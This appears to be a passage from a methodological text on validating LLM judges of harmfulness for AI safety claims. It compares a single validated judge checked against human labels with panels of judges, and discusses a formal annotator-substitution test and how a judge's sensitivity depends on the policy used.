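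Relying on one validated judge gives the claim a definite meaning, because a written policy determines what counts as harmful. It also excludes verdicts from judges that follow other policies, and frees money for human labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a formal test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. The judge passes if the substitution doesn't lower agreement among the annotators by more than a set margin. If the annotators belong to different groups, researchers can also compare the judge with a typical member of each group and require it to pass in every group, although passing in all of them becomes less likely as the number of groups grows. A safety team should run the test separately on each system's responses.

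The weakness of this approach is that validation applies only to the policy and responses used. Of the four main judges Weng and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another. The team also needs new human labels for each new system.

For most safety claims, the best basis is one judge plus fresh human labels of both systems' outputs, because neither requiring judges to agree nor averaging their scores can detect a mistake they all make. Ameur and colleagues recommend random human checks as the default, with a panel of judges as a sensitivity analysis. The panel is still useful for showing whether readers with other judges would reach the same conclusion. If the human labels confirm an improvement but one admissible judge disagrees, the team can claim an improvement under its stated policy but should not call it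 judge-invariant.
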